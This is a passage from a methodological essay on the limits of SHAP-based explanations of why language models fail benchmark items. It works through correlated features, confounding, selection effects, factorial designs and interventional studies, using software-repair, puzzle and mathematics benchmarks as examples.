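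The puzzle example shows how much this could matter. Suppose we rename depth "difficulty" and length "leakage". The surrogate doesn't use leakage, so leakage gets 0% of the total mean absolute SHAP in the interventional version, but it gets 37% in the conditional version, which by coincidence is almost exactly the Codewars figure. Barbero Jiménez's surrogate may well have used the leakage features heavily, but we can't tell from the percentage. The surrogate's coefficients could show whether it did. Since the surrogate is linear, they also give the interventional SHAP values directly.

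The calculation is also approximate because Chen and colleagues' method for conditional SHAP in linear models treats the features as jointly normal. The Codewars data include a yes/no column for each programming language, and these columns are far from normally distributed.

The percentages depend just as much on the grouping. Easy exercises have more finishers, so the two completion counts could belong under difficulty. Barbero Jiménez admits that no feature belongs to one group alone. Moving both counts would leave only the days since publication under leakage, and he describes this feature as less influential than the completion figures. If it ranks below both counts, leakage's share falls from 37.4% to less than 12.5%, and difficulty's rises above 71%. The count for the same language could equally go under programming language, since popular languages have more users to finish an exercise.

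Even the publication date is ambiguous. Both GPT-4o-mini and people did better on older exercises. Barbero Jiménez suggests that either solutions to older exercises have had more time to spread, or the site has become stricter and today's exercises are harder than old ones of the same rank. He writes that his results don't favour either explanation. Treating the date as a measure of leakage means assuming the first explanation.

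However the features are grouped, 37.4% is a share of absolute SHAP values. It doesn't mean that GPT-4o-mini would have solved 37.4% fewer exercises without leaked solutions. The study gives good reason to suspect leakage but doesn't measure how much of the performance came from it.

### A total that contains its parts

*PHRBench* defines total prompt length as the sum of the lengths of the question, the false statement and the answer options, so the total overlaps with each of the other three features. The surrogate covers only prompts that contain a false statement, and it predicts how likely each prompt is to lead language models to reject the statement and answer correctly. Total prompt length ranks first with 20.75% of the attribution, followed by the length of the answer options (8.78%) and the length of the question (8.76%). The length of the false statement ranks eleventh (3.40%).

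Together the four features account for 41.7% of the attribution, although three of them would carry all the information. The surrogate's trees can often split on one of the parts instead of the total, so the higher attribution for total length doesn't show that it matters more than question length. With interventional SHAP, the surrogate would also have to make predictions for prompts shorter than their own questions.

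The paper takes the weak interactions between features as a sign that they "capture largely complementary aspects" of the prompts, but features can contain the same information without interacting. For example, if a surrogate adds half the effect of length to half the effect of an exact copy of length, the two features have no interaction. The largest interaction in PHRBench is in fact between total prompt length and question length.

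Length, in some form, probably provides much of the information this surrogate uses. To find out which part of the prompt matters, one could refit the surrogate without total length and see how the shares of the three parts change, though the lengths of the parts may also be correlated with each other.

### Dropping features

A common remedy is to remove features that the others largely predict. The usual measure is the variance inflation factor:

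$$\mathrm{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1 - R_j^2}$$

The variance inflation factor of feature j is 1/(1 − R²ⱼ), where R²ⱼ is the R² of a linear regression that predicts feature j from all the other features. In their study of software tasks, Al-Haque and Johnson removed the feature with the highest factor, recalculated the rest, and repeated this until every factor was below 10. This removed nine features, including the total number of changed lines.

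The filter works well for detecting features that are exact sums of others. In PHRBench, total prompt length is the sum of three other features, so it has an R² of 1 and an infinite variance inflation factor. But the three parts also have infinite factors, since any one of the four features can be calculated from the others, and the formula doesn't show which to remove.

Filtering by variance inflation factor is much less effective against ordinary correlation. After filtering, the feature with the highest factor in Al-Haque and Johnson's data still had a value of 7.59, so the other features predict about 87% of its variation. In the puzzle example, where length and depth agree 90% of the time, the factor is only 2.8. Both features easily pass the filter, although conditional SHAP moves 40% of depth's credit to length. The factor also measures only linear overlap. After the filtering, surrogates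 that used only patch features or only repository features still had nearly the same AUC.

Removing a feature doesn't remove its influence on the scores either. If we drop length from the puzzle data, depth gets all the credit, including any that should go to length. In Al-Haque and Johnson's plot, the number of deleted lines is in the top row. Because the total was removed, this number may partly reflect the size of the patch, so the plot isn't good evidence that deletions in particular make a task hard.

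### Grouping features

An analyst can treat correlated features as one player instead of dropping them. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) applies the Shapley formula to groups, so that all the features in a group become known together. In the example where length enters three times, the length group and depth each get −0.15, instead of −0.225 for length and −0.075 for depth. The division of credit no longer depends on how many ways the analyst measured length.

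The method also needs far fewer calculations. With three groups, as in the Codewars study, there are only eight coalitions to evaluate.

Adding up the SHAP values of single features can give a different result from computing one value for the whole group. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two agree if the groups are independent and the prediction is a sum of one term per group. In their simulations with linear models, the two results moved further apart as the correlation grew. The Codewars surrogate is linear, so it meets the second condition, but its groups are correlated. Barbero Jiménez also took absolute values before adding, so opposite contributions within a group couldn't cancel.

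Someone still has to choose the groups, and Jullum and colleagues write that there is "no gold standard" and that it can help to try several groupings. They suggest grouping features by meaning or by correlation. Barbero Jiménez grouped by meaning, which left correlated features in different groups. Aas and colleagues grouped by correlation and reduced the 28 features of their mortgage model to 12 groups.

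Grouping by correlation would probably put the Codewars difficulty rank and the numbers of finishers in the same group. The shares of credit would then depend less on the SHAP variant, but they would no longer separate difficulty from leakage, which was the purpose of the study.

### Using a causal order

Asymmetric Shapley values drop the symmetry condition. They average only over the feature orders in which a cause comes before its effects. If deeper puzzles are longer because they take more words to describe, depth always comes first, so it gets the full −0.3 and length gets nothing.

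Causal Shapley values still average over all feature orders but use a different value function, which gives the unknown features the values they would have if someone had set the known ones directly. For example, making a puzzle deeper would also make it longer, but adding words would not make it deeper.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) compares these methods for linear models under different causal relations between two features. The same comparison for the long and deep puzzle, with 90% agreement, gives the following values, with length before depth in each cell:

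| Assumed relation | Interventional | Conditional | Asymmetric conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth makes puzzles longer | 0, −0.3 | −0.12, −0.18 | 0, −0.3 | 0, −0.3 |
| Length makes puzzles deeper | 0, −0.3 | −0.12, −0.18 | −0.24, −0.06 | −0.12, −0.18 |
| Something else affects both | 0, −0.3 | −0.12, −0.18 | −0.12, −0.18 | 0, −0.3 |

Every row uses the same surrogate and data, and only the assumption differs. In the asymmetric version, changing the assumption moves length's share of the credit from 0% to 80%. These methods are useful when the analyst knows how the features came about, but they can't be used to find this out.

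For some benchmarks, the causal order of the features is known. In the arithmetic experiment by Suau and colleagues, a program fixed the depth of nesting before a language model wrote the word problem, so the length of the text can't have affected the depth. The order is harder to establish for tasks from GitHub. A large repository may require larger patches, but a project's age and popularity could also lead to both a large repository and complicated bugs. These two explanations belong in different rows of the table.

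## When a task property can be called a cause of failure

Al-Haque and Johnson write that the difficulty of software tasks is "largely driven by patch fragmentation and repository scale". *PHRBench* treats its SHAP values as facts about the fitted predictor, but still introduces its features as "factors that may trigger" a successful answer. The causal words "driven" and "trigger" imply that changing only that property of an item would change the language model's success rate.

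For the length of a puzzle, the average effect would be

$$\mathrm{E}[Y(\text{long})] - \mathrm{E}[Y(\text{short})]$$

where Y(long) is the score a puzzle would get if someone made it long. A benchmark run usually gives only E[Y | long] − E[Y | short], which compares puzzles that happen to be long with puzzles that happen to be short. The two differences agree if long and short puzzles are otherwise alike on average.

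Sometimes it isn't clear which change a causal claim refers to. An agent never sees the reference patch of a software task. If a maintainer rewrote that patch to do the same thing in twice as many hunks, the bug and the tests would stay the same, and so would the agent's success rate. "Patch fragmentation drives failure" can therefore only be true as a claim about bugs, for instance that a bug is harder to fix when its repair requires changes in more places. Al-Haque and Johnson acknowledge that a task with a simple reference patch may require complex reasoning, and vice versa.

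### What interventional SHAP would need

Interventional SHAP changes the surrogate's inputs and leaves the items alone, so it never observes the effect of a change. Under the right conditions it could still estimate one. When only length is known, the value function sets length to "long" for every item, keeps each item's other features z, and averages the predictions. If the surrogate has learned the true success rate for every combination of features, the result is

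$$\sum_z P(z)\,\mathrm{E}[Y \mid \text{long}, z]$$

Statisticians use this same formula, known as adjustment, to estimate E[Y(long)] from non-experimental data. It is valid if the other features include every confounder (anything that affects both length and the score), if none of them is an effect of length, and if the items were chosen without regard to their scores. A high AUC is not evidence that these conditions hold, because a surrogate can predict well even when all three fail. Sarpong and Commey call for explicit causal modelling to support causal claims. Causal Shapley values include such a model in the calculation, but the analyst has to supply it.

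### Synthetic and real tasks in one data set

Suppose half the tasks in a data set are synthetic and half are real. An agent solves 80% of the synthetic tasks and 40% of the real ones, regardless of patch size. If 90% of synthetic tasks have small patches and 90% of real tasks have large ones, the agent solves 76% of the tasks with small patches and 44% of those with large patches. A surrogate without a column for whether a task is synthetic or real will predict 0.44 for a large patch, and patch size will get a SHAP value of −0.16 even though it has no effect. With that column, the surrogate can learn that patch size makes no difference within either group, and the interventional SHAP value of patch size falls to zero.

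Al-Haque and Johnson's data have this structure. Their 45,769 tasks come from two collections, and none of the 54 features records which. One collection, SWE-smith, contains synthetic bugs, and the other, SWE-rebench, contains real issues. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), the announcement of the data set, gives the figures before exclusions:

| | SWE-smith | SWE-rebench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 37,221 | 9,764 |
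| Repositories | 124 | 1,577 |
| Attempts per task | 4 | 8 |
| Success rate of one attempt | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Tasks with any success | 64.9% | 73.9% |

Single attempts succeed at nearly the same rate across sources, so the source can't produce a gap as large as the one in the example when the surrogate predicts the share of successes. But the sources may still differ in difficulty for patches of the same size. The "any success" measure has a more obvious problem, because real tasks had twice as many attempts and score nine points higher on it. If real fixes also tend to be larger, pooling the sources would make large patches look easier than they are, which would work against the study's main finding.

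There is also evidence that a bug's origin affects its difficulty, even in the same code. *BugPilot* (2025) used an AI agent to create bugs in 128 repositories that SWE-smith also uses. These bugs were harder for three language models than SWE-smith's, and the hardest were those the agent had introduced by accident while adding a feature. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) created synthetic bugs that language models solved less often than the real issues in SWE-bench Verified. The surrogate would therefore need a feature for how each bug was made, not just whether it was synthetic. *SWE-smith* (2025) advises against using its tasks for evaluation, partly because nobody has analysed closely enough how faithful they are to real issues.

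An analyst could check this by fitting a separate surrogate to each collection. If the number of deleted lines ranked first in both plots, pooling would not explain its rank. Other confounders are harder to remove. Al-Haque and Johnson mention that the language model may have seen some of the repositories in training, which could raise its success rate there. Popular repositories are probably larger and more common in training data, but the analyst usually has no data on what a model was trained on.

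### Depth that works through length

The numbers from the patch example also work for puzzles. Suppose half the puzzles are deep. Deep puzzles take more words to describe, so 90% of them are long, while 90% of shallow puzzles are short. A language model solves 80% of short puzzles and 40% of long ones, whatever their depth. It therefore solves 76% of shallow puzzles and 44% of deep ones.

A surrogate with columns for length and depth gives depth an interventional SHAP value of zero, the same value patch size received. Zero was correct for patch size, but depth does affect success. Making a puzzle deeper usually makes it longer, which lowers the success rate by 32 percentage points on average. This drop is the total effect of depth. The direct effect, with length held fixed, is zero because depth acts only through length, which is called a mediator.

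Predicting what happens if next year's puzzles are deeper requires the total effect of depth, while finding out whether nesting itself makes the model fail requires the direct effect. Dropping length from the surrogate would give the total effect and keeping it would give the direct effect, but only because this example has no confounders.

The data sets in the patch and puzzle examples are identical apart from their column names, so no calculation on the data can distinguish the two examples. They differ in how the items were created. A task's source comes before its patch, and a puzzle's depth comes before its wording.

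Suau and colleagues' arithmetic experiment shows how this can affect a published ranking. The share of arithmetic words received 19.5% of the attribution, but a language model chose those words after the program had fixed the expression's depth. If deeper expressions lead that model to use different words, part of the 19.5% is an effect of depth.

### Items kept because models failed them

Benchmark builders often discard items that current models solve, to keep the test difficult. This can create correlations that the original items didn't have. Suppose length and depth are independent, and each is true of half the puzzles. The builders test one model, which fails exactly the puzzles that are long, deep or both, and they keep only those. Every remaining short puzzle is deep, but only half of the remaining long ones are, so length and depth now have a correlation of −0.5.

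A second model solves 80% of shallow puzzles and 40% of deep ones, regardless of length. On the filtered benchmark, it solves 40% of the short puzzles and 60% of the long ones. A surrogate trained on length but not depth would show that longer puzzles are easier. Adding depth as a feature would fix this, but filtering creates the same kind of correlation with properties that nobody has measured.

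A mild form of this selection occurs in *UNVEILING* (Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2025), a study of puzzles from linguistics olympiads, school competitions in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. To exclude puzzles that language models might already know, the researchers asked GPT-4o the questions without the translated sentences and dropped 29 of 93 puzzles after inspecting the answers. This precaution is sensible, but it kept puzzles in well-documented languages only if GPT-4o did poorly on them without the translations. The remaining puzzles in those languages may therefore be unusually hard.

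### Every wording with every question

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by creating the variation themselves. Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, asked seven language models whether an item belongs to a set, such as whether "apple" is in a set of four fruits. They built 3,024 queries from 22 sets of four words or numbers, listing the elements in every possible order, and phrased each query in 2,880 ways.

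Their first class of templates shows how the phrasings arise. The prompt can name the set first or the element first (2 options). It can say "set" or "list" (2), use one of four nouns for the element (4), say "include" or "contain" (2), quote the elements in one of three styles (3), and list them in one of five formats (5). Multiplying these gives 480 templates. A second class of sentences adds another 480, and two classes of Python programs add 960 each. Every template goes with every query, so each model answered 8,709,120 prompts. The error counts below follow from the accuracies:

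| Model | Accuracy | Errors, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 94.670% | 464,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.470% | 46,000 |
| Mistral-24B | 98.512% | 130,000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.892% | 9,400 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 98.832% | 102,000 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.467% | 46,000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.462% | 47,000 |

This is a factorial design, in which every option of one feature appears equally often with every option of the others. Each of the five list formats appears in 96 templates of the first class, and the set comes first in 48 of those, so order is statistically independent of format. Both orders also appear with the same 3,024 queries, so the queries can't be a confounder. If a model does better when the set comes first, the order caused the difference on these prompts.

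The grid also makes a surrogate unnecessary. The value function for a known order and format is the model's measured accuracy, averaged over all templates that share them. Interventional and conditional SHAP then agree, and the shares describe the language model's own accuracy. Hergert and colleagues don't name the surrogate behind their plots, if they used one.

Their beeswarm plots for the first class show the six highest-ranked yes/no features for each model, with one dot per template and red for templates that have the feature. Every model shown in the main text had a different top feature. The order of the set and the element had a consistent effect within several models, but some did much better with the set first and others with the element first. In the simpler Python prompts, code that creates the set by splitting a string was associated with lower accuracy in every model except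 the smallest Llama, where it mattered less.

These rankings don't show how large the effects are. Qwen2.5-32B made about 9,400 errors in total, and the first class contains 1,451,520 of its prompts. Even if all its errors were in that class and on prompts with the same order, accuracy on the other order would be only 1.3 percentage points higher.

### Five columns for one choice

To make the plots, Hergert and colleagues converted each feature with several options into separate yes/no columns, a method known as one-hot coding. This brings back some of the correlation that the design had removed. Exactly one of the five format columns is "yes" in any template, so a "yes" in one rules out a "yes" in the others. For k equally common options, the correlation between two of the columns is

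$$-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

which is −0.25 for the five formats and −0.5 for the three quotation styles. Columns from different features, such as a format and a noun, remain uncorrelated.

Like separate columns for topic, these columns let interventional SHAP create impossible prompts, with two list formats at once or none. The coding also affects the ranking, because mean absolute SHAP is larger for features present in about half the items, given the same coefficient. In a linear surrogate, it is 0.5|β| for the order of set and element, but only 0.32|β| for a single list format. A feature with many options therefore tends to rank lower, because its credit is split across several columns with smaller values. Treating the five columns as one player avoids both problems. The finding that models prefer opposite orders doesn't depend on the coding, since order has only two options.

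Hergert and colleagues also conclude that a related word misleads most models more than an unrelated one, but their design is incomplete here. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, wrongly answered "yes" to 5.7% of questions about an element removed from the set and to 4.4% of questions about an "intruder" from another set. The first figure covers 16 sets whose elements belong together and six sets of unrelated words or numbers, while the researchers asked about intruders only for the 16. Comparing the two rates on those 16 sets alone would be fairer.

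Wording is much easier to vary on its own than difficulty. Replacing braces with square brackets doesn't change the question, whereas adding elements to the set makes the question harder but also lengthens the prompt. Hergert and colleagues kept every original set at four elements, after finding in preliminary tests that larger sets led to more errors. Their grid therefore shows how phrasing affects an easy task, but not what makes a task hard.

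### Separating density from hardness

Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, tried to vary difficulty while holding a related property nearly fixed. The tasks are satisfiability problems, which ask whether any assignment of true or false to a set of variables meets every condition, or clause, in a list. Many benchmarks use random problems and vary the density, which is the number of clauses per variable. Models often fail near a critical density, where problems are also hardest for conventional solving programs. Verma argues that these results can't show whether a model responds to density or to hardness, because the two change together.

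His main comparison uses two families of problems built from graphs. The "expander" and "ladder" families have nearly the same density, about 2.67, and the same maximum number of variables per clause. The expander problems require much longer proofs. At about 60 variables, a standard solver ran into a median of 5,550 dead ends on them, compared with 117 on the ladder problems. If hardness for a solver caused language models to fail, they should do better on the ladder problems. Each model attempted 60 problems from each family:

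| Model | Expander (hard for solvers) | Ladder (easy for solvers) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 18% | 38% | +20 |
| Llama 4 | 53% | 22% | −32 |
| Mistral 3 | 30% | 47% | +17 |

The pooled gap is +1.7 points, which could easily be chance. Density didn't predict accuracy consistently either. Verma concludes that problems that are hard for a solver are not necessarily hard for a language model, and that anyone who uses solver hardness to explain a model's failures should first show that it also makes problems hard for the model.

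The evidence supports that caution, but the test of hardness was weaker than the solver results suggest. The language models attempted problems with 12 to 30 variables. At 24 variables and below, the solver's median count was only about 3.5 times higher for the expander problems, compared with 47 times at 60 variables. No problem in either family has a solution, so a model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would score 100%, and the gaps may partly reflect which formulas make a model more likely to give that answer. The design also couldn't completely isolate hardness, because the two families differ in their graphs, which makes one harder, and about 20% of the ladder clauses are shorter than the rest. Verma acknowledges both differences.

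A second experiment held hardness fixed. Verma took five versions of a problem about fitting pigeons into too few holes, then renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, which provably doesn't change the length of the shortest proof. Llama 3.3 fell from 100% correct to 6.7%, while Llama 4 rose from 0% to 6.7%. With only five base problems, the sizes of these changes are uncertain, but the way the formula was written clearly affected Llama 3.3's accuracy.

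Verma also checked whether a reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, writes more when a problem is harder for the solver. Among the expander problems, the correlation was 0.33, but it fell to −0.01 after he controlled for the number of clauses. The number of clauses is a confounder here, not a mediator, because graph size determines both the clause count and how hard the solver has to work.

### Splitting words in olympiad puzzles

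Some researchers start with an association in existing items and then change the items to test it. Choudhary and colleagues labelled 64 olympiad puzzles, with 629 problems in 41 languages, for 50 linguistic features. They tested ten language models with six prompts each and correlated every model's score per puzzle with the features:

- The more features of word structure a puzzle had, such as endings that mark person or tense, the worse the models did. The correlations ranged from −0.22 for the weakest model to −0.64 for GPT-4o.
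- The more features a puzzle had with only just enough examples to work them out, the worse most models did (−0.45 to −0.59 in eight of the ten).
- The more a puzzle's features resembled English, the better the same eight models did (0.26 to 0.49).

The puzzles come from two collections, so these correlations have the same weakness as the pooled software tasks. Of the 64 puzzles, researchers wrote 41 to test language models, and the other 23 come from the UK olympiad. GPT-4o scored 65.7% on the first group and 18.6% on the second. The olympiad puzzles also have more linguistic features per question and fewer examples of each. Any other property that makes olympiad puzzles harder would therefore contribute to the correlations.

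Choudhary and colleagues then split the words in nine puzzles into morphemes, the smallest parts that carry meaning, separating them with a space or an @ sign. They compared each puzzle with its original version, so differences between the collections no longer mattered. Llama3-70B improved on eight of the nine puzzles, and its average score rose from about 27% to 50%. Its score on the ninth, in Ayutla Mixe, stayed at zero. Spaces and @ signs worked about equally well. Three of the weaker models hardly benefited.

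They take this as evidence that word structure was the main obstacle, and suggest that better tokenisers, the programs that cut text into pieces for a language model, would help. Marking the boundaries did raise scores, but possibly for another reason. The annotators placed the boundaries using the puzzles' answers and grammars of the languages. Finding where words divide is part of solving such a puzzle, so the split words revealed part of the solution, and a human contestant would probably have done better with them too. Splitting words at random places would help separate the two explanations, since it changes the tokens without revealing the real boundaries.

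The experiment also changed something other than the feature in the correlation. The split made the boundaries visible but left the number of word-structure features in the puzzles the same. Selection may also have exaggerated the gain. The researchers chose nine puzzles on which the models had done badly. Some of those low scores were probably bad luck with a particular prompt, so almost any change to the text could have raised them.

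### Removing information from bug reports

Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, went from association to intervention on a larger scale. They labelled the kinds of information in 441 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified and ran an agent with three language models on each report three times. In a regression that controlled for report length, reference patch size and a human estimate of difficulty, the odds of success were 3.2 times as high when the report suggested a fix in words and 4.0 times as high when it suggested one in code.

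For 65 reports that contained every main kind of information, they then deleted one kind at a time and ran the agent again. Deleting the suggested fixes multiplied the odds of success by 0.65, so having them raised the odds by a factor of about 1.5. The two analyses cover different sets of reports, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the experimental effect is much smaller than the association. Part of the association may come from the bugs themselves, since people are more likely to suggest a fix for a bug they understand, and such bugs are probably easier. Deleting both the fixes and the clues about the bug's location multiplied the odds by 0.42.

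Bug reports that linked to other discussions or websites had about half the odds of success, after the same controls. Bruno and colleagues doubt that the links do any harm, and suggest that they are a sign of bugs whose explanation is scattered over several places. The agent opened a linked resource only once in 8,649 runs. A SHAP plot of the same data would probably show links lowering the chance of success, but deleting them would be unlikely to help.

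Intervention can also measure the effect of a property that never varies in the original benchmark. All 441 reports contain a summary of the bug, so the regression could not estimate its effect, and SHAP would give it a value of exactly zero. Deleting the summaries made no clear difference, but other constant properties can have very large effects. In *SWE-sweep* (2026), agents have to find bugs in a repository as well as fix them. The model Sol 5.6 solved 2.9% in the standard version. When the prompt for 684 of the bugs included information from the original issue reports, it solved 75.3%.

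Every task in SWE-bench comes with an issue report, so a surrogate fitted to the benchmark's results cannot show whether having a report affects success. Similarly, the prompt features rank low in Al-Haque and Johnson's plot, which means that differences in wording between existing prompts predict little, but an agent without the prompt might still fail almost every task.

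## What attributions can show about reasoning

It is tempting to read a beeswarm plot as a description of how a language model thinks. If items with many steps have strongly negative SHAP values, the model seems unable to reason through many steps. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The feature, here the number of steps, measures how much reasoning an item demands.
2. High values of the feature have large negative SHAP values.
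3. No rival explanation accounts for the failures.
4. Therefore the model reasons poorly.

This argument is strongest when people have checked the feature's labels, the surrogate predicts well on benchmarks it has not seen, and the researchers wrote the items so that only the feature varies. We could then be confident that raising the feature makes the model fail more often. But any conclusion about reasoning would still depend on whether the feature measures reasoning, whether bad reasoning is what lowers the score, and whether every zero score is a wrong answer.

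Whether a model reasons poorly also depends on what counts as a reasoning failure. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) defines one as a response that departs significantly from the expected "logical coherence, contextual relevance, or factual correctness". Under that definition a wrong date is a reasoning failure, so a low score is almost enough to conclude that the model reasons poorly, without any SHAP values. The survey distinguishes fundamental failures, which come from a model's architecture and appear in many kinds of task, from weaknesses in one domain and from answers that change when the question changes slightly. Saying that a model "reasons poorly" suggests fundamental failures, but the three can't be told apart from the results of a single benchmark.

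### Features named after reasoning

A measure has construct validity if it measures the quality it is named after. Naming a feature after a quality doesn't make it valid, as with the completion counts that the Codewars study listed under leakage. The number of steps is similarly doubtful as a measure of reasoning, because adding up a hundred numbers takes a hundred steps but very little thought.

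The rubrics by Zhou and colleagues are better candidates because they describe what each level of reasoning demand involves. The team counts three of the 18 as reasoning: logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, and abstraction and learning. GPT-4o rated the items, and a panel of people also rated some of them. If GPT-4o gave high ratings to whatever it found hard, the gaps between its ratings and the panel's should correlate with its failures. Zhou and colleagues found rank correlations between −0.10 and 0.06 for the three reasoning rubrics. These are reassuringly close to zero, but with about 50 items per rubric, the team could have missed a moderate correlation.

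They then applied the rubrics to 20 benchmarks and benchmark splits that researchers have used to argue that language models can or can't reason. For each one they plotted how many items fall at each level of each demand, and looked for two weaknesses. A benchmark lacks sensitivity if its items cover only a narrow range of reasoning levels, and it lacks specificity if other demands make its items hard. The main profiles look like this:

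| Benchmark | Used to argue that models | Reasoning level of most items | Other demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | reason poorly | 4–5 | High formal knowledge, novelty and volume |
| OlymMATH, Easy and Hard | reason poorly | About 3 in Easy, 4 in Hard | High formal knowledge in both |
| RIMO-N and RIMO-P (olympiad answers and proofs) | reason poorly | About 4 in both | RIMO-P requires much more written explanation |
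| SVAMP (elementary word problems) | reason well | About 1 | Low |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | reason well | Low | Low |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | reason well | 2–3 | Formal knowledge |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | reason well | 3–4 | High volume and novelty |
| GPQA (graduate science questions) | reason well | About 3 | Expert knowledge |
| SuperGPQA | reason well | About 3 | Specialist knowledge in hundreds of fields |

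These profiles show how one model can appear to support both sides of the debate over whether models reason. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs is close to perfect on GSM8K but scores 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. Zhou and colleagues therefore want to ask how much models reason instead of whether they do. Microsoft explains that a model's ability score is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success. A model's score drops most between two sets of items when one set is below that level and the other is above it. Models much stronger or weaker than the Qwen model lost less than ten points between OlymMATH Easy and OlymMATH Hard.

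AI companies often cite scores on Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, as evidence of reasoning. Diamond items require more expert knowledge than the full set, but slightly less reasoning. A surrogate trained to predict failure on them would mostly learn how knowledge demands affect failure.

A narrow range of reasoning levels also distorts SHAP rankings. Nearly all the items in OMEGA, a large collection of mathematics problems, have reasoning levels of 3 or 4. With so little variation, logical reasoning could rank near the bottom of a SHAP plot for OMEGA even if the model fails every item that demands much more reasoning. Models do worse on OMEGA's unfamiliar problem types than on its familiar ones, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to novelty because the other demands are almost equal.

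Zhou and colleagues' most contentious case is *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues. It tested models on four kinds of puzzle, including the Towers of Hanoi, that get harder as the number of discs, blocks or people increases. Models trained to write out long chains of thought beat ordinary models on medium-sized puzzles but collapsed on larger ones. Their chains grew longer until the collapse, which Shojaee and colleagues took as evidence against real reasoning. According to Zhou and colleagues, the puzzles' reasoning levels stay between about 2 and 4, while volume, the amount of work a puzzle takes, reaches higher levels. They attribute the collapse mainly to volume. They also reject the opposite inference, that a longer chain of thought means more reasoning, because some easy problems take a long time to write out.

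This seems more plausible than the original interpretation, but it also relies on labels, and nobody has tested it by making the puzzles longer while holding their reasoning demand fixed. It also depends on what counts as reasoning. Zhou and colleagues count metacognition, which in their scheme includes critical thinking, among the other demands that make these puzzles and RIMO-P hard. If checking one's own work is part of reasoning, both benchmarks are less confounded. "Volume" also describes which puzzles are hard without explaining why a model that can move five discs fails with fifteen.

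### Ninety-nine per cent per step

One possible explanation is simple accumulation. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what came before, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing t steps is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^t$$

With p = 0.99, it solves 90% of ten-step items but only 37% of hundred-step ones, although no step is harder than any other.

If a language model gets each step right 99% of the time, and half the items in a benchmark have ten steps and half have a hundred, step count gets a SHAP value of −0.27 for every long item and +0.27 for every short one. A surrogate that uses only step count reaches an AUC of 0.79. In log-odds, the mean absolute SHAP value of step count is 1.40, more than three times that of the top feature in the study of 45,769 software tasks. Step count would dominate the beeswarm plot even though the language model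 is as accurate at the ninetieth step as at the first. Raising its accuracy per step to 99.9% would let it solve 90% of the long items, about the same share as it already solves of the short ones.

The formula also provides a baseline. If the success rate per step is constant, the logarithm of the success rate per item falls in a straight line as steps are added. A model that solves 90% of ten-step items succeeds at about 99% of steps on average, and at that rate it would solve about 37% of hundred-step items. If it solves only 10% of them, its average success rate per step has dropped to about 97.7%. Only this extra decline suggests that long items are harder for some reason beyond having more steps. SHAP values for step count combine the extra decline with the ordinary accumulation of errors.

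Real models do decline faster than a constant error rate per step would predict. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it answered without writing out any thoughts. If it had got each step right 99% of the time, its accuracy would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

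To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they added errors, which shows that mistakes in a model's earlier answers make it more likely to err again. Models that generate reasoning before answering were not affected by the added errors. Sinha and colleagues conclude that failures to carry out a plan should not be mistaken for an inability to reason.

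Errors also cluster in more realistic work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that software agents got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. A difficult stretch of a task could produce several errors in a row, so the first mistake may not explain the whole increase. But the increase fits the experiment with altered histories, and it means a long task can fail because of one mistake the agent never repairs.

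Researchers disagree about what that first mistake usually is. *LEAD* (2026) attributes many failures on long puzzles to execution, because the plan is often trivial or given in the prompt. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) traces failures on long tasks to short-sighted early choices, and finds that making a model look ahead before choosing helps a good deal. *Locating Hidden Failures* attributes the first mistake to reasoning or planning in 46% of failed runs. These findings may all be correct, since the papers study different tasks.

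SHAP values for step count are negative whether a model fails because of a constant error rate per step, bad planning or a growing context. The position of the first error helps distinguish these explanations. With a constant error rate, a model that reaches step 80 without an error is as likely to make one at that step as it was at step 2. Bad planning would concentrate first errors near the start, and a growing context would shift them towards the end. Checking this requires a record of each step, but benchmark data usually contain only the final score.

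### Zero scores without an answer

Even a carefully designed set of items can produce misleading scores if the test stops the model too early. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, gave 150 mathematics questions from the MATH benchmark to three Qwen models, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per response. An automatic scorer marked 77 of the 450 responses as not correct:

- 49 reached the limit before giving a final answer.
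- One reached the limit after giving an answer.
- Three ended by themselves without an answer that the scorer could read.
- 24 were complete and, according to the scorer, wrong.

The token limit cut off 64% of the zero-scoring responses before they reached an answer. Two DeepSeek models had this problem on only five of 300 responses, and none of the models had it on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When Yang and Hou raised the limit to 8,192 tokens for the DeepSeek models, all five responses reached an answer, and the scorer accepted three.

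Items that require long derivations are most likely to hit the output limit, so the cut-offs can look like an effect of step count. Suppose a model would answer 90% of both short and long items correctly, but the limit stops it on 40% of the long ones. It then scores 90% on short items and 54% on long ones. If half the items are long, being long gets a SHAP value of −0.18, even though length doesn't affect the quality of the model's answers.

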